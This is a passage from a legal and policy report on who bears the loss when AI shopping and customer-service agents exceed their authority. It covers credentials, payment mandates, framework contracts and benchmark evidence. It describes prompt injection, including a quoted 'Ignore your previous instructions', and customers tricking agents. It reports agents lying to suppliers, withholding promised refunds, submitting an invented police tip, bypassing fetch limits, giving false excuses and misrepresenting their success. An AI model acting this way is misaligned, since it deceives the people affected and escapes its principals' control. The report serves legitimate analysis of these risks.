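A consumer who has to keep the goods will want the shopping agent's provider to pay for the mistake, but the provider's terms of service will often make that difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum describes disclaimers of responsibility for transactions between users and merchants as one way for providers to manage this risk, but says courts might refuse to enforce one that puts all the responsibility on the user, for example because it is unconscionable.

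If the broad reading of section 10 were right, users could undo an agent's mistakes whatever the provider's terms said. On the narrow reading, section 10 governs errors between the user and the seller, and does not affect how the user and the provider divide the loss. A user who relies on the commentators' broad reading may therefore have much less protection than they think.

If the terms allow a claim, the consumer could argue that the provider promised an agent that would stay within spending limits and supplied one that did not. The damages would probably be lower than the $4,500 overspend, because the consumer still has the goods. If they can resell everything for $3,500, they have lost $1,500. A clause capping the provider's liability at one month's subscription of $20 would make even a successful claim pointless.

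The consumer would be better off if the provider were their legal agent, because it might then have to repay the overspend. Stern and Greenwood warn providers that this role brings fiduciary duties, which require an agent to put the customer's interests first. Providers therefore have good reason to deny in their terms that they are anyone's legal agent. Courts look at what the parties agreed to do as well as the label they used, so the denial is not conclusive. But a company that only supplies software for the user to direct has a strong argument that it never agreed to act for the user.

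Many providers build their shopping agents on another company's AI model, and may be unable to pass losses on to that company. Stern and Greenwood found that many model companies' terms place a great deal of liability on the business that builds the agent, including unlimited liability for certain claims. A small provider bound by such terms has a strong incentive to shift the risk to its users.

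Public enforcement may be more effective than individual claims, since few consumers will sue over $1,500. Stern and Greenwood suggest that state attorneys general might investigate shopping agents whose mistakes harm customers often or seriously enough. A provider that advertised a spending limit that its agent regularly exceeded would be an obvious target, because the advertisement could be deceptive.

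The outcome of any claim may depend on a record of what the user asked for. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that companies keep logs of what their AI agents do and why, partly because a log can help show that a user authorised a purchase. In Case C, the same log should contain the $500 instruction, which would help the consumer. But the provider will usually hold the log, so a consumer who sets a limit should keep their own copy.

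## Can a business tell counterparties what its agent may not promise?

A business can usually avoid being bound by its AI agent's unauthorised promises if it shows counterparties the agent's limits before they make a deal. A customer who has just read that discounts above 10% need staff approval cannot reasonably believe that the AI agent may give 15% on its own. A general warning that AI makes mistakes protects the business much less. Buyers who use AI agents likewise need to show sellers the agents' limits. In Case C, the consumer's $500 limit gave little protection because the seller never saw it. Payment companies are now developing ways to send such limits with an order.

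### General warnings and specific limits

Suppose the chat window in Case A displays "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." The customer learns that some of the agent's statements will be wrong, but not which ones, so the 15% discount looks no more doubtful than the price of the sofa or the delivery date. If the warning made it unreasonable to rely on the discount, it would also make it unreasonable to rely on anything else the agent wrote. The retailer does not want that, because it installed the agent to take orders.

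Now suppose the line reads "Our assistant can offer up to 10% off. Larger discounts need approval from our staff." The retailer has now told the customer how large a discount this agent may offer. The customer's only basis for thinking the agent could offer 15% is the agent's own statement, and an agent cannot establish its own authority. The notice would also help the retailer in a court that treated the offer as the retailer's own act, because the customer would know that the retailer did not mean to give 15% without approval.

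The notice has to reach the customer before they accept, since a business cannot add a limit to a contract it has already made. It works best when it appears as the customer asks for a discount. A limit on a page of terms that the customer never opened may have no effect, as happened with Quoine's notice about abnormal prices.

The AI agent can deliver the notice itself. The agent cannot expand its own authority by what it says, but a customer who has read "I can't go above 10%" has reason to doubt a later offer of 15%. If the agent then writes that a manager has approved 15%, the customer may think this is the staff approval the notice told them to expect. A careful retailer would therefore explain how approval arrives, for example in an email from a named employee. It would also need to follow its own rule, because a customer who has received 15% off three times despite the notice can reasonably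 think the notice is out of date.

Retailers have a commercial reason to hide the figure, because customers who see "up to 10%" will ask for 10%. They could instead write that a discount becomes final only when staff confirm the order, which would make the chat only negotiation. But if software confirms every order automatically, a customer who receives a confirmation at $8,500 has good reason to think the retailer has approved the price.

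A clause such as "We are not liable for anything our assistant writes" is meant to remove the business's liability without informing customers of what the AI agent may promise. Courts often examine such clauses for fairness when the customer is a consumer, and Paddy Power's exclusion of liability for system errors failed partly on fairness grounds.

### Does everyone already know that AI makes mistakes?

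A deployer might argue that it needs no warning because everyone knows that AI systems invent facts. The courts in Hamm and Hangzhou took nearly opposite views of how far people trust chatbots, and the survey evidence is thin. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which only 13.6% trusted AI with complex service requests. Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents, commissioned the poll. The figure also concerns complex requests, and someone who doubts that a chatbot can trace a lost parcel may still believe the price it quotes.

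Better evidence of distrust would not decide whether reliance is reasonable either. People know that shop assistants make mistakes, but they do not have to doubt every ordinary offer. If one in 50 of a retailer's AI discounts exceeded its limit, a customer with no other information would be right 49 times in 50 to trust a discount. Treating distrust as a defence would also help the business with the least reliable agent most.

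Common knowledge should count for more when an AI agent makes claims outside its deployer's business. If the furniture retailer's agent tells a customer that a desk will reduce their income tax, the customer has little reason to think the retailer knows whether that is true, and good reason to check. The customer has more reason to rely on what the agent says about the retailer's own prices, because nobody is better placed than the retailer to know them.

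Rida (2025) argues in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that the standard in European law remains a human consumer, even when consumers use AI agents of their own. The law should not demand expertise from people because software assists them, so Rida rejects the argument a seller might make that a shopper with such help should have noticed more.

### Reaching a person in California

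A customer who doubts what an agent says can ask a member of staff, and a new California law will make this easier at large companies from 1 January 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and protects customers who live in California. During regular business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for a person on any platform the business uses for customer service. They must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. They also may not present a chatbot as human.

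Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law does not determine whether a chatbot's promise is binding, and it expressly preserves a business's duties under other laws. A company therefore cannot escape a promise merely because a person was available.

The law could still affect what a customer may reasonably believe. If an AI agent offers 40% off on a Tuesday afternoon, a customer who could have reached an employee in 15 minutes has less excuse for not checking the offer. If the agent makes the same offer at 11 p.m. and says it ends at midnight, an appointment the next day would come too late. A business that keeps customers waiting for an hour will also struggle to argue that customers should have checked. The law should change little for an ordinary 15% discount, because the customer has no reason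 to ask anyone about it.

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are preparing for the deadline by building transfers to human staff into their AI products. A transfer helps with disputed promises only if the employee can see what the AI agent has already offered.

### When the customer manipulates the agent

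In Case B, where a customer coaxes the retailer's AI agent into offering 80% off, what the customer wrote matters more than the hour spent bargaining. "I'm buying a whole living room" and "another shop is cheaper" are reasons for the retailer to lower its price, while "Ignore your previous instructions" works only because of a weakness in the software.

A customer may plead with a human clerk, but may not forge a note from the manager. Typing a fake message from head office into a chat with an AI agent is much the same, and ordinary rules on fraud should let the retailer cancel the sale. The same is true if a customer wins a discount by lying, for example by falsely claiming to be a nurse.

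Other manipulation fails because it shows what the customer believed. A customer who tells an AI agent to disregard its discount limit evidently thinks it has one, and so cannot claim to have believed that the agent had authority to exceed it. Courts can reach this result without a special rule about manipulating software. Rida describes a comparable rule in most European civil law systems, under which a representative's authority fails if the representative abuses it and the other party knows.

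A customer might trick an agent without lying or mentioning a limit. Suppose a customer reads online that the retailer's AI agent gives 30% off to anyone who asks it to play a generous uncle, and tries it. The customer writes nothing false, but knows that the discount comes from a fault and not from a decision by the retailer. Another customer who makes the same request as an innocent joke and gets 15% off should keep the discount, because they had no reason to suspect anything. The court should therefore ask what the customer understood, which may be easier to prove than how the software failed.

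A customer who persists without using tricks is harder to condemn. If the customer asks "can you do any better?" twenty times and the agent eventually agrees to a 20% discount, the retailer has simply deployed a weak negotiator. If the agent agreed to 80%, the customer would still lose because the discount is so large.

A dishonest seller could also manipulate shopping agents by hiding instructions on a product page to ignore their users' budgets, a technique called prompt injection. If that is why the agent in Case C spent $5,000, the seller knew that the order did not reflect the consumer's wishes and should not be able to enforce it. But if a stranger planted the instructions in a customer review, an honest seller's position is no worse than in the original case.

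### Credentials that state an agent's limits

The risk of prompt injection is one reason to put a limit somewhere other than the AI agent's instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a system that lets a merchant or other online service check the limit itself. The system extends two existing standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on someone's behalf, as when a calendar app reads a traveller's bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect lets a provider such as Google confirm who a user is.

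The proposed system uses three tokens, which are small digital records that other parties can verify:

1. The user logs in to the identity provider, which issues and signs an ID token containing information about the user.
2. The user registers the AI agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and authorises this agent to act for this user. It can also set out the limits on the agent's authority and when that authority expires.
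4. The agent presents its credentials to the merchant. The merchant verifies the tokens and checks what the agent may do before giving it access.

An agent cannot vouch for its own authority. The delegation token solves this problem because the statement of authority comes from the user. A seller who has verified the token has the kind of written authorisation that PT Satria never saw. If the token authorises the agent to spend up to $500, it also proves that the agent may not spend $5,000.

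In this system, a program can easily check whether a price exceeds $500, but not whether a chair is "suitable for a small flat". South and colleagues think that limits written in ordinary language are too unreliable to enforce alone. They suggest that a language model translate the user's words into precise rules, which the user then reviews. They accept that users may overlook mistakes in the translation, and that people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without reading.

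### How AP2 carries a user's limits

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to shopping. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that Google developed AP2 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, a nonprofit industry group. The FIDO Alliance says the main addition in version 0.2, published alongside the donation, is support for purchases made when the user is not present.

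In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user authorises the agent through signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Suppose a consumer wants an AI agent to buy a desk chair for up to $500 while they are at work. The agent drafts "open" mandates containing these conditions. The consumer approves them on a screen that must run without a language model, so that the shopping agent cannot control what the consumer sees.

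When the agent finds a chair, the merchant signs a record of the items and the price. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, using a key named in the consumer's open mandates. The merchant must check the purchase against every condition in the open checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment credentials, and sometimes the card network, must do the same with the open payment mandate. These checks must run in conventional code that gives the same answer every time. If any check fails, the purchase should not go through.

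An order for $5,000 should therefore fail, but the merchant may not be the one to stop it. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the amount as part of the payment mandate, which the merchant does not have to check. To protect privacy, the agent also shows each company only the conditions relevant to its own check, so a merchant could follow the protocol exactly without learning that the limit was $500.

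AP2 also cannot guarantee that a mandate matches what the user asked for, because the shopping agent drafts it. If the agent writes $5,000 when the consumer said $500, and the consumer approves the mandate without reading it, the consumer will probably be bound, like the condominium buyer who signed without understanding the agreement. The specification leaves disputes to others, though the signed mandates and receipts should be good evidence of what each party saw.

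Few sellers yet have information about what a consumer has authorised an AI agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks did not routinely exchange these details. EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by AI agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that several protocols will coexist. In Europe, Rida expects digital identity wallets to carry statements such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a merchant could check online, but the wallets are being introduced gradually.

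### What if the seller does not check?

A seller who could easily have checked a limit but did not may be unable to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. No court appears to have decided this for a signed mandate, but it would follow from the rule that a counterparty must inquire when it has good reason for doubt. The table applies this to Case C, assuming that the consumer linked the agent to their account with the seller.

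| What the seller had | Could it reasonably trust the $5,000 order? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate, and no system for receiving one | Yes | It had nothing to check |
| A checkout mandate with a $500 limit, which its software ignored | Very probably not | The consumer had told it the limit |
| The same mandate, which its payment processor failed to check | Very probably not | It chose someone else to do its own check |
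| A valid checkout mandate, with the $500 limit only in the payment mandate | Probably | It never saw the limit, and the payment was approved |
| A system that requires mandates, but it accepted this order without one | Doubtful | It skipped its own safeguard |

The first answer could change as mandates become common. A court would be unlikely to blame a small shop in 2026 for not supporting AP2. But if most sellers come to check mandates automatically at almost no cost, a large retailer that chooses not to will find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable.

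The consumer may not need to argue about authority. If checking the mandate counts as an agreed security procedure, section 10 of UETA lets the consumer avoid an order that the seller failed to check. South and colleagues describe authenticated delegation as the digital equivalent of such a procedure. The agreement may be the hardest part to show, but a seller that asks for a checkout mandate and receives one has arguably agreed to check it. Payment networks could remove the doubt by requiring the check in their rules and making both sides accept them. The right to avoid the order would matter most in a court that attributed every order to the consumer and did not ask what the seller believed.

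Signed records could also help the retailer in Case A. AP2 makes merchants responsible for their prices and discounts, and requires them to sign each checkout. The retailer could program its checkout system never to sign for less than $9,000. A customer who had been promised $8,500 in the chat would then see the higher price before paying. The retailer could also tell customers that only the signed checkout is an offer. Otherwise, the customer could argue that the chat had already produced a contract.

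### Terms that businesses agree in advance

Businesses that regularly trade with each other can set limits for both sides' AI agents in a framework contract. The May 2026 draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, prepared for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL, offers such terms. Under them, the contract states what the automated systems may do, and each business warrants that it has set up its own system to match. A business is normally bound by what its system does, but the parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome".

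The draft offers three definitions of that phrase. An outcome can be unexpected because it falls outside the contract's limits, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from the settings the system's user chose. The last definition is risky for a counterparty. Suppose the contract allows discounts of up to 20%, but the seller sets its AI agent's limit at 10%. If the agent offers 15%, the seller might argue that it is not bound, even though the buyer could not have known about the lower limit. The duty to match settings to the contract weakens that argument, but the first definition avoids it.

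The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. Take the wholesaler whose AI agent quoted $20 for a $200 chair, and suppose its contract with the retailer had set a minimum price of $150. The draft's four options would have these effects:

- **Option A:** the order does not bind the wholesaler.
- **Option B:** the wholesaler must object promptly, and both businesses then review the order and may agree to release it.
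- **Option C:** the order does not bind the wholesaler, which must promptly notify the retailer whether it rejects or accepts the order.
- **Option D:** the wholesaler must reject the order promptly, or it remains bound.

Option B gives the wholesaler little protection, because a retailer that stands to gain $90,000 has no reason to agree. Under Option A, the retailer might resell the chairs before learning that it never had a contract. Option C requires notice but does not specify the effect of silence. Option D seems the best of the four for most trading partners, since the wholesaler can escape an obvious error and the retailer knows that silence means the order stands. The wholesaler would need staff or software to review orders soon after they arrive.

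With agreed limits, a court would not have to decide whose knowledge counted, because both businesses knew the minimum price before their systems began trading. However, these terms affect only the parties to the contract. The drafters also warn that the terms would need changes for consumers, whom the law protects against unfair terms, so the furniture retailer could not simply copy them onto its website.

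## How reliably do AI agents keep within their authority?

AI agents keep to simple limits most of the time, but in recent tests they have skipped required steps, given in to persistent customers and left a promised refund unpaid. In a dispute, a customer can more easily defend trusting an agent if agents of that kind usually follow their instructions, and a retailer will find it harder to plead mistake if it knew that its agent often failed to follow them.

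No published test appears to measure exactly what happens in Case A, where a furniture retailer's AI agent offers a 15% discount despite an instructed limit of 10%. The closest evidence comes from simulated customer service and from small shops that AI agents run.

### Following a company's policy

Many tests of customer-service agents build on tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark. The agent gets a written company policy and access to the company's records, and another AI model plays the customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026) says that the successor, tau2-bench, has two kinds of task. In some, the customer wants something the policy forbids and the agent must refuse. In others, the agent must change the records correctly, for example by rebooking a flight.

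The agent passes if the records end up in the right state and it has told the customer everything the task requires. An unauthorised refund changes the records, so the agent fails. But an agent that promises a forbidden refund in the chat and never issues it leaves the records correct, and may pass unless the task checks that statement. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which adapted the airline tasks in November, has an AI judge record whether the agent followed the policy, but does not count that judgement in the score. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's promises stay within its authority, and customers rely on those promises.

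*CXBench* (2026) measured how often AI agents reach the right outcome without following the required process. Its 120 tasks cover banking, insurance, healthcare and other fields where regulations govern how a company must handle a request. Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 840 runs. They reached the right outcome in 69.29% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.81%. The agent therefore broke a process rule in about 80% of the runs with the right outcome.

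The 86% figure includes process failures, which can be things like processing a return before the customer has confirmed it, so it does not measure how often the agents made unauthorised promises. A customer who gets the right refund has no complaint about the steps. The 31% of runs with the wrong outcome are more worrying for someone relying on the agent, although they may include runs where the agent did too little as well as runs where it gave too much.

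*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) added checks to tau-bench that come closer to Case A. The checks flag an agent that refunds more than the customer paid, applies a discount of the wrong value, or lets a customer manipulate it into bypassing policy.

Even with clear definitions, violations are hard to count. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited 1,980 published tau-bench runs by two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first labels paired some completed actions with unrelated results, and the researchers had to correct them. Of the 221 cases that complied with the spending rules, only 22 involved a completed charge or refund. A compliance rate across all conversations can make an agent look more reliable with money than it is, because it includes conversations in which the agent moved no money and so could not overspend.

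The customers in these tests are also mostly cooperative. *PolicyGuide* mentions a separate benchmark, CRAFT, with hostile customers. An ordinary tau2-bench score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave in Case B, where a customer spends an hour coaxing the agent into offering 80% off.

### Promises made and not kept

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a test called Vending-Bench in which it gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine and tells the model to make as much money as it can in a year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

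In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), each model ran a vending business alone six times and competed in four arena games. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw from sale, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. All three made false statements to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

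Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up deliberately. A real supplier that cut its price because of such a statement might accuse the agent's user of misrepresentation.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in an earlier test, in July, Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54 over six games in the arena. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came first. At one point, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. The totals do not show how much customers were owed, or whether the model had promised to pay.

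The clearest broken promise came from Claude Opus 4.6 in February. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts that the model agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired Snickers bar but never paid, because "every dollar matters". The refund was $3.50, according to Inc. Few people would sue over that amount, but an agent that runs a shop surely has authority to refund an expired snack, so the operator of a real shop would have little basis for disputing the promise.

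Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also broke a promise to competitors by selling below a minimum price soon after proposing it. That promise would have no legal force, because courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements.

Vending-Bench scores models only on their final bank balance, so paying a refund lowers the score, while breaking a promise may not. The results show what models do when their goal rewards bad faith, not how often an ordinary customer-service agent breaks a promise. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied, so a high score did not require dishonesty.

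Conduct also varied from one model release to the next. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though the model still joined price cartels. A few weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that a newer model told a supplier about a competing quote that did not exist. A deployer that upgrades its agent's model after testing cannot assume the test results still hold.

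### Working around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have;
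- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

In all but the second of these cases, the model got past a barrier when it should have stopped. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the form was a police department's tip line, which Claude Haiku 4.5 used to submit an invented tip about a homicide, writing, "I may have information regarding this case".

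Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from it.

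A shopping agent might treat its user's spending limit in the same way, although none of these incidents involved a price or a contract. Suppose a consumer tells an agent to spend no more than $500 per order, and the agent buys a $900 set of chairs as two orders of $450. Each order passes the seller's check, but the consumer would probably have refused the purchase.

An agent may also refuse to accept the other side's limits. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) describes an October experiment in which six AI assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim window had closed. The assistants could read the live web, but Vals AI intercepted their messages and simulated the replies. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to a member of parliament's office. Three assistants threatened court proceedings.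 Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely gave it as the reason for the late request.

A user who asks an assistant to pursue a refund does not obviously authorise it to lie. But if the train company had paid because of the false excuse, a court that treats an AI agent's words as its user's own might have ordered the user to repay the money, even if the user had never seen the message.

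### Yielding to pressure

Real shops provide the best evidence of how agents behave under pressure, because people enjoy trying to make the agents break their rules. Fortune (2026) described an experiment in which about 25 of its editors and reporters tested Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. Vendo refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. A ban on a type of product may be easier to follow than a limit on discounts, since it leaves customers less room to argue for a little more.

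Earlier agents were much more generous. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic partly blamed the shop's poor results on training that made the model too eager to please. For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, a tool for collecting payment before ordering goods, and an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

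The improved shop still failed in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists there talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). One showed it forged documents stating that the company's board had suspended for-profit sales. A real shop should be able to cancel a sale that a customer obtained this way, just as it should if the customer had used a fake message from head office.

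### Budgets and bargains

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) is the closest experiment to Case C, where a consumer's shopping agent spends $5,000 despite a $500 limit, but it is more than a year old. In the experiment, a buyer's agent with a fixed budget bargained with a seller's agent. Two weak models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-7B, accepted deals above the budget in more than 10% of cases. The stronger models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and o3, generally stayed within budget. Another strong model, o4-mini, occasionally went over budget under extreme pressure on price, but only at the lowest budget level.

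Newer models are probably even better at comparing a price with a number in their instructions. In the experiment, overspending also became more serious when the user's budget was low, so the errors most affected the people least able to afford them.

An agent can stay within its budget and still buy badly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. The best models came close to the ideal result for consumers only when the search system worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew.

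*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026), a study of supply contracts, also measures bargaining skill. It compares agents with theoretical predictions for rational negotiators on how often they reach a deal, how long they take and how much of the possible gain they secure. In law, an agent does not exceed its authority merely by bargaining badly. If a consumer sets a $500 limit and the agent pays $480 for a chair worth $300, the agent has stayed within its authority, and the consumer generally has no claim against an honest seller.

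### What a small error rate means for a large retailer

Suppose a large retailer's AI agent has a million conversations a year in which a customer asks for a discount. If it makes an unauthorised offer in 2% of them, it makes 20,000 such offers. If half of those customers accept, and each discount is $500 too large, as in Case A, honouring the accepted offers costs the retailer $5 million.

Data from real use give some idea of plausible rates of misbehavior, though not for discounts. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives a much lower rate for working around restrictions, under 0.01% of completions.

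A completion is a single response by the model, and a conversation contains many. *Beyond IVR* (2026) reports an average of about 29 turns per tau-bench conversation, so if the agent takes half of them, it responds about 15 times. If each response has a chance *p* of containing an unauthorised offer, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such offer in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.01% and *n* is 15, about 0.15% of conversations would contain an unauthorised offer.

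| Conversations with an unauthorised offer | Offers per year | Cost if half the customers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | $25,000 |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | $375,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | $5 million |
| 10%, near the overspending rate of the weak models in 2025 | 100,000 | $25 million |

The table shows the effect of scale and is not a forecast. It also treats errors as random, although they are likely to cluster. A badly worded instruction to an AI agent can affect every customer until someone notices, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a policy gives the wrong discount at only one counter. If a customer posts a phrase that reliably produces a 30% discount, the previous month's average will no longer be a useful guide to losses.

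Customers can also try repeatedly. At a rate of 2%, someone who starts 50 separate conversations has about a 64% chance of getting at least one unauthorised offer. The successful transcript might look exactly like the one in Case A. The retailer would need the other transcripts to show that this customer had already run into the limit many times and knew about it.

### Do simulated results predict real behaviour?

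Simulations can make agents look more reliable than they are, because simulated customers are less inventive than real ones. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, told PYMNTS that this was the main reason the real shop did worse than the simulated one. AI programs had played the customers in the simulation, whereas real people "created all of these strange scenarios" (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*). The agents also made different errors. Those in the 2026 simulations withheld refunds, while those running real shops in 2025 gave stock away. The comparison is rough because the models and instructions differed, but a retailer that had seen only the simulations would not have prepared for agents giving stock away.

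Other tests make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. The tasks were long, and in each the agent ran into a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent that mistakes a test of restraint for a test of persistence may violate a restriction that it would respect in real use.

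For some models, even the direction of the bias is unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made those choices better or worse.

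Simulations are therefore a better guide to how deployed agents fail than to how often they fail. Customers have talked real shops' agents into excessive discounts, as happened at the small British business with the 80% discount code, but no simulation can predict how often that will happen at a particular retailer. The damage also depends on safeguards outside the model, such as a checkout that rejects any price below the retailer's minimum.

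A deployer can measure how often its own agent exceeds its authority by comparing every discount the agent has offered with the limit in force at the time. It should count offers made in the chat, not just completed sales, because a customer may rely on a promise that never reached the checkout. It should also report the rate separately for conversations in which the customer pushed for a larger discount, since thousands of routine questions about delivery would otherwise hide the failures.

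## Who should bear the risk of an agent's unauthorised promise?

The deployer should usually bear the loss, because it can prevent most unauthorised promises far more easily than its customers can. The main exception is an offer so odd that the customer can see something has gone wrong. Recent proposals in the United States have focused more on keeping deployers responsible than on that exception.

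### The case for making the deployer pay

In Case A, a furniture retailer's AI agent offers 15% off despite a 10% limit. The retailer chose the agent, and could have tested it or put a hard limit on its offers. The retailer also gains from the agent through lower staff costs and extra sales. If it could keep those gains and leave the losses with its customers, it would have little reason to fix the agent.

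Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a company might escape many legal rules by giving work to software, because those rules depend on what someone intended and AI systems do not have intentions as humans do. They propose that courts either presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who use the system to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. They accept that the law sometimes excuses people who meant no harm, but argue that this reasoning does not extend to software, because the excuse exists mainly to protect human freedom. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation claims over honest mistakes, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak.

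Contract law already uses an objective test, so this theory changes less there than in copyright or defamation. Its most useful principle for Case A is that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. If the retailer would have to honour a clerk's 15% discount, it should have to honour the AI agent's. The same principle also limits what deployers owe, because a shop need not honour an 80% discount that no sensible customer would believe, whether a clerk or an AI agent offered it.

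Gervais and Nay take a different view of intention. They draw on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when particular legal rules should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The difference could matter if an AI agent promises a refund that, according to its log, it never planned to pay. A fraud claim over a broken promise usually requires proof that the promisor did not mean to keep it. Ayres and Balkin would let a court presume an intention not to pay if non-payment was foreseeable, whereas Gervais and Nay would presumably give more weight to the log.

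Deployers can also find support in Ayres and Balkin, who wrote in 2024 that users could not yet reasonably rely on what language models produce, though this might change as errors became rarer. However, they were discussing people who publish a model's claims about someone else. A customer who asks a shop's AI agent about the shop's own prices has much better reason to trust the answer.

*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) may lead businesses to stop using AI agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. The concern is serious for agents that could injure people or disrupt other companies' systems. It is weaker for discounts, because a retailer rarely risks more than the value of the goods it sells, and the largest losses come from offers that no customer should believe.

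### When the customer is the better safeguard

In Case B, a customer spends an hour coaxing the agent into offering 80% off. No manager is watching, so only the customer can see that the offer is absurd before anyone acts on it. A rule that always made the retailer pay would reward people for hunting for faults, and the retailer would probably recover the cost by charging honest customers more.

*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) describes a compromise proposed by the legal scholar Vincent Ooi. The business that deploys the software would bear the risk of its failures, except where it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law has a similar aim. Deployers might call every offer they regret an obvious mistake, but a court can reduce this danger by making them prove what the customer knew or should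 have noticed.

### Comparing the cost of precautions

A common principle in the economics of law is to place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. It resembles a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 American negligence case, under which a precaution is worth taking if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of the loss and *L* is its size.

Take again the large retailer with a million discount conversations a year, where half of the customers accept and each unauthorised discount is $500 too large. Suppose also that:

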